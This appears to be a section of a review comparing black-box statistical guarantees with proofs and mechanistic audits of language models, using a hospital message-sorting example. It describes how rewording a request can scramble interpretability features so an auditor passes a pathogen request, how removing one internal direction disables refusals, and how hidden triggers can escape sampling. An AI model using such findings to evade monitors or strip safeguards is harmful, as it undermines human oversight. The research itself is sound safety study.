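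## Statistical guarantees compared with verified understanding of the model

The limits in the previous section come largely from seeing only a model's outputs. An obvious remedy is to examine its internals, but researchers disagree about how much this would help. Some argue that people can rely on a model without knowing how it works if they measure its errors properly. Others argue that real assurance requires access to the weights, or even a mathematical proof.

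### The case for leaving the box closed

In his 2024 interview with Quanta Magazine, Candès describes a branch of statistics that treats the outputs of black boxes as "statistical objects". When the host, Steven Strogatz, suggests that "the black box can stay black", Candès replies, "Absolutely." In his example from drug discovery, he has no idea what the models that score candidate compounds do. But by checking their predictions on molecules outside the training data, his group can choose a score threshold that guarantees 80% of the selected compounds are of interest. The drug company then tests those compounds in a laboratory, so it needs to know the average error rate.

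Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, argues that language models will probably remain black boxes. They have billions of interacting parameters, and many different architectures and training algorithms work well, so there may be no single set of laws to discover. Biologists rely on statistics more than physicists do because they usually can't derive a system's behaviour from known principles, and Su expects the same of people who study language models.

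This is a good argument for using statistics, but only weakly justifies ignoring what happens inside the model. Biologists use microscopes as well as statistics, and Su recommends using any available measurements of a model's intermediate steps. Researchers may also be able to understand one mechanism in a model even if they can't derive all of its behaviour.

Cherian, who helped develop the variable-level filter for long answers, writes in a talk abstract published by the UChicago Data Science Institute that methods that assume nothing about the model are valid very generally, but that this generality makes it hard to find guarantees that are also useful in practice. The empty answers and oversized prediction sets in earlier sections are examples of this problem.

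### The case for opening it

Casper and colleagues argue the opposite in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors who have the weights can attack the model more effectively, study its internal activity and retrain it to see what it might be capable of. The paper also recommends giving auditors information about how the developer trained and tested the model. This access makes failures easier to find, but estimating how common they are still requires a random sample.

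Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a more demanding approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. The proof holds only for the world as the mathematical model describes it. For the hospital, that model would have to describe what happens to patients after the system sorts their messages, and any mistake in the description could make the guarantee wrong. If the hospital samples real messages instead, it doesn't need this description, but it has to assume that future messages will resemble the sample.

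### What a proof offers that a sample does not

A random sample can be unrepresentative or miss a rare input that matters, while a proof that covers every possible input avoids both problems. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies how understanding a model can make such a proof shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activity, what algorithm it has learned.

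They trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and one attention head, a component that selects parts of the input and copies information from them. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The simplest proof is to run a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task. The order of the numbers hardly matters to the models. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest one dominates.

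A shorter proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. The results on these sequences set a lower limit on accuracy for all the others. Using more of the explanation shortens the proof further, but the limit gets looser:

| Proof | Proven lower limit on accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.9% (exact) | 140 trillion |
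| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use more of the explanation, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. But a sample would do better on this task. If a model made one mistake on 1,000 random sequences, the Clopper-Pearson bound would put its accuracy at 99.5% or higher with 95% confidence. Unlike that bound, the proof has no 5% chance of being wrong.

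Even so, a proof about average accuracy doesn't rule out rare failures. A proven minimum of 95.3% still allows mistakes on nearly 790,000 sequences. Such a proof also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which in this experiment were all equally likely. The hospital can draw messages from its inbox, but it can't write down their distribution. A proof would be more useful to the hospital if it covered every input of some kind, for example by showing that the model never marks a message containing the words "chest pain" as routine. That proof would cover even a trigger too rare to appear in any test.

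### Why proofs get weaker as models grow

Where an explanation is incomplete, the proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the model behave in the worst possible way. In practice, small errors in different parts may largely cancel out, but the proof can't assume this without an explanation of why they cancel. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these worst-case errors as a key challenge.

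They also had to write their proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way around this, using a crosscoder, an extra network trained to describe a model's activity at many layers with one shared list of features. A general recipe then turns the crosscoder into a proof, moving through the model one layer at a time. At each layer,

error limit ≤ K × (error limit at the previous layer) + new error,

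where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose a model has 12 layers, each of which can double an error and adds a new error of 0.01. The final limit is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41, which is over 4,000 times the error added by any one layer.

The paper tested crosscoders on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error arose because several features affected the same neuron at once. A crosscoder trained to reduce this overlap retained 63% of its full performance when only the strongest feature was kept at each neuron in one layer, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

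Better explanations can also tighten the bound. The paper cites work on networks that learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra, in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound with less computation. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unresolved whether methods that verify toy models can scale to the most advanced systems, and the crosscoder results don't settle it.

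### Explanations that come from a stand-in

A single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, so many explanations of these models rely on a stand-in network trained to reproduce a layer's activity using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these features stay the same when someone rewords the input. In their example, the strongest features for one request concern growing a pathogen, so a safety auditor would block it. After a small rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

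They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording for nine stand-ins from five model families. In the worst layer of one GPT-2 stand-in, replacing a single word with a synonym left about 8 or 9 of the 20 features in common, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2. For a stand-in for the newer model Gemma 2, the figures were about 15 and 10. The stand-ins may not account for all of the change, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word after 21% of the single-word replacements.

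Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to put an upper limit on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates, for any activity in a region around the reworded versions of a sentence. Retraining one GPT-2 stand-in to reduce this limit cut it by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive rewording. Their proofs cover one layer at a time because the verification programs can't yet handle a whole language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to the related problem of finding circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out a particular task.

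### Same outputs, different mechanism

Claims about how a model computes its answers may be impossible to settle from any number of outputs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove this with two small networks, one whose units feed back into one another and one that passes signals along a chain in one direction. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give exactly the same probabilities for every result.

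The networks differ in integrated information, a measure of how much a system's causal power depends on its parts working together. The network with feedback has 0.28 bits, and the chain has 0. One contested theory identifies integrated information with consciousness, but He and colleagues use it only as a test case for measurement. An experimenter who sees only those inputs and outputs can't tell which network has feedback, even after a billion trials. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

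A large enough random sample would expose a hidden trigger, but these two networks give the same outputs for every input in this experiment. If two sorting models always assigned the same urgency levels, either model would affect patients in the same way. The mechanism matters if the hospital wants to know, for example, whether the model uses a patient's postcode, or to predict what happens after someone modifies the model.

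Partial access to a network's internals may not be enough either. He and colleagues left one unit unrecorded in another four-unit network. With that unit hidden, networks whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits, out of a maximum possible value of 1.21 bits, produced identical data. Any valid 95% interval must therefore be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, regardless of the number of trials.

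### The price of a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues measure how hard a claim is to establish by its information distance, D\*. To find it, one compares the real mechanism with every mechanism that would make the claim false. For each of these, one calculates the average evidence that a single trial provides in favour of the real mechanism, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. D\* is the evidence against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, using the best possible mix of experiments:

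D\* = max over mixes of experiments of [ min over false alternatives of (average evidence per trial) ].

If D\* is 0, any procedure with a false-alarm rate of at most α will assert the claim with probability at most α, even when it is true. If D\* is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D\*

trials. This follows the same logic as the auditor's bets in an earlier section. At α = 5%, the evidence has to reach 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3. If each trial adds 0.01 on average, the experiment needs at least 300 trials. He and colleagues prove that an adaptive experiment can approach this minimum as α shrinks.

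Their main application is to circuits. For example, if a sentence mentions Anna and Ben and ends with "Ben gave a drink to", the model should answer "Anna". A second version ends with "Anna gave a drink to", so the answer is "Ben". The experimenter runs the model on the first sentence but replaces the outputs of a few attention heads at the last word with their outputs from the second. If the model switches to "Ben", the intervention succeeds. A set of heads counts as carrying the answer if its success rate over random sentence pairs exceeds a threshold such as 90%.

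The cost rises steeply as the success rate gets closer to the threshold. He and colleagues measured this in a small network trained on a different task, using sets of its internal units and a 90% threshold:

| Best set's success rate | Minimum average number of interventions | Median number their certificate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.25% | 85,600 | 328,000 |

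Having the weights doesn't remove the need to sample prompts, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. A common shortcut is to test many sets of heads on one batch of prompts and report that a set passed. When even the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this shortcut still passed a set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This is the same mistake as choosing the best of 100 prompts for the hospital's model and then certifying that prompt on the messages used to choose it.

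### The audits of language models

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, recalling capital cities, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot. Before collecting the final data, they registered each claim and the number of interventions they predicted they would need to certify it.

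They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The three uncertified claims concerned the smallest model and a 98% threshold, and their best sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time. The limit was 200,000 interventions per claim, but at a true rate of 98.04%, the formula above gives a minimum of over 700,000.

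The pilot had already suggested that each registered claim was true, so the score of 220 out of 223 doesn't mean that almost any claim about a mechanism can be certified. Each certificate has its own 5% error allowance, so the guarantee by itself would permit up to 11 false certificates on average across 223 claims. But in a separate check, every certified set exceeded its threshold on new sentence pairs. The intervention figures exclude the search and pilot, which used about 8 million interventions.

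Models with similar accuracy had different circuits. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capital cities almost perfectly, but the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the smaller and the larger model. Proving that a set is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller set, which takes many more interventions than finding one set that works. Ruling out all 165,600 pairs of heads in the 3-billion-parameter model took about 331,000 interventions. Ruling out every set of three, with the same number of interventions per set, would take about 63 million.

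He and colleagues also tested how models refuse harmful requests. In five models, 120 to 200 live queries were enough to certify that removing one direction (a particular pattern of internal activity) stops refusals on more than 90% of such requests. On a set of 572 harmful requests, the models refused between 65% and 91% before the direction was removed and at most 1.4% afterward. A high refusal rate alone would not have shown how heavily this safeguard depends on one internal pattern.

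These audits attach finite-sample guarantees to claims about real language models, but the claims are narrow. The circuit results cover attention heads at the last word of sentences built from templates, on tasks the models already did well. They don't explain how a model would sort a patient's message. Certifying that one set of heads carries the answer also doesn't rule out other mechanisms in the model, such as one that responds to a hidden trigger.

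### Using internal signals in a statistical guarantee

A team can also use internal measurements without claiming to understand them. Split conformal prediction works with any score fixed before calibration, including one computed from a model's activations. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a score for answers sampled from the model.

At each layer, they convert the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token. They then measure how surprising the sampled answer is according to that layer, with and without the question:

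information from the question = surprise without the question − surprise with it.

They add this up over the layers and rescale it so that the sampled answers to one question are comparable. The final score gives equal weight to this quantity and how often the answer recurs. The rest of the procedure is the same as for prediction sets built from text alone, so the coverage guarantee is the same.

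The internal score produced smaller sets than an existing method that uses only outputs. On trivia questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, the average set shrank from 2.30 to 1.98 answers, and the miss rate fell from 21.5% to 19.2%, both below the 30% limit. On medical exam questions, the average set shrank only from 1.70 to 1.63 answers.

The clearest gains came when Wang and colleagues calibrated on one academic subject and tested on another. Averaged over five models, the miss rate fell from 14.4% to 11.9% and the average set shrank from 2.17 to 1.80 answers. They don't claim that this restores the guarantee, and it doesn't, because questions from different subjects are not exchangeable.

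Using internal evidence in a conformal score is safer than reading features and trusting their labels. An auditor who relies on features may approve a dangerous request if rewording scrambles them. Rewording can also make a conformal score less informative, but the prediction sets then get larger and keep their coverage, as long as the calibration questions vary in the same way. The hospital can't compute this score through an ordinary interface, but a provider could return it with each answer. The hospital would only need the provider to compute the score in the same way during calibration and use, and wouldn't have to believe the provider's account of what it means.

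### Matching claims to evidence

The two sides disagree less once the claim is specific. Candès's approach suits claims about how often a model is wrong in use, while claims about mechanisms or about every possible input may need access to the inside. The table uses "sample" for random draws that someone has graded:

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model missorts at most 2% of the hospital's messages | A sample of those messages | Future messages must resemble the sample |
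| The prediction sets contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time | A calibration set, with a score from outputs or activations | The 90% is an average over patients |
| Accuracy is at least 95% on a mathematically defined set of inputs | A sample, or a compact proof | Compact proofs of whole models have worked only for very small networks |
| The model never makes a certain mistake on any input of a defined kind | A proof, or a check of every input | Neither is yet practical for a large language model on free text |
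| A small set of attention heads carries the answer to a task | Random interventions inside the model, with a certificate | Covers only the prompts and components tested |
| No smaller set of heads carries the answer | Interventions that rule out every smaller set | The cost grows rapidly with the size of the sets |
| A stand-in closely matches a layer of the model near a given sentence | A verified limit on the difference | Covers one layer at a time |
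| The model contains no hidden harmful mechanism | A proof that covers every relevant input and mechanism | No such proof exists for a large language model |
| The system's actions will have only acceptable effects on the world | A proof that uses a world model and a safety specification | Depends on the accuracy of both |
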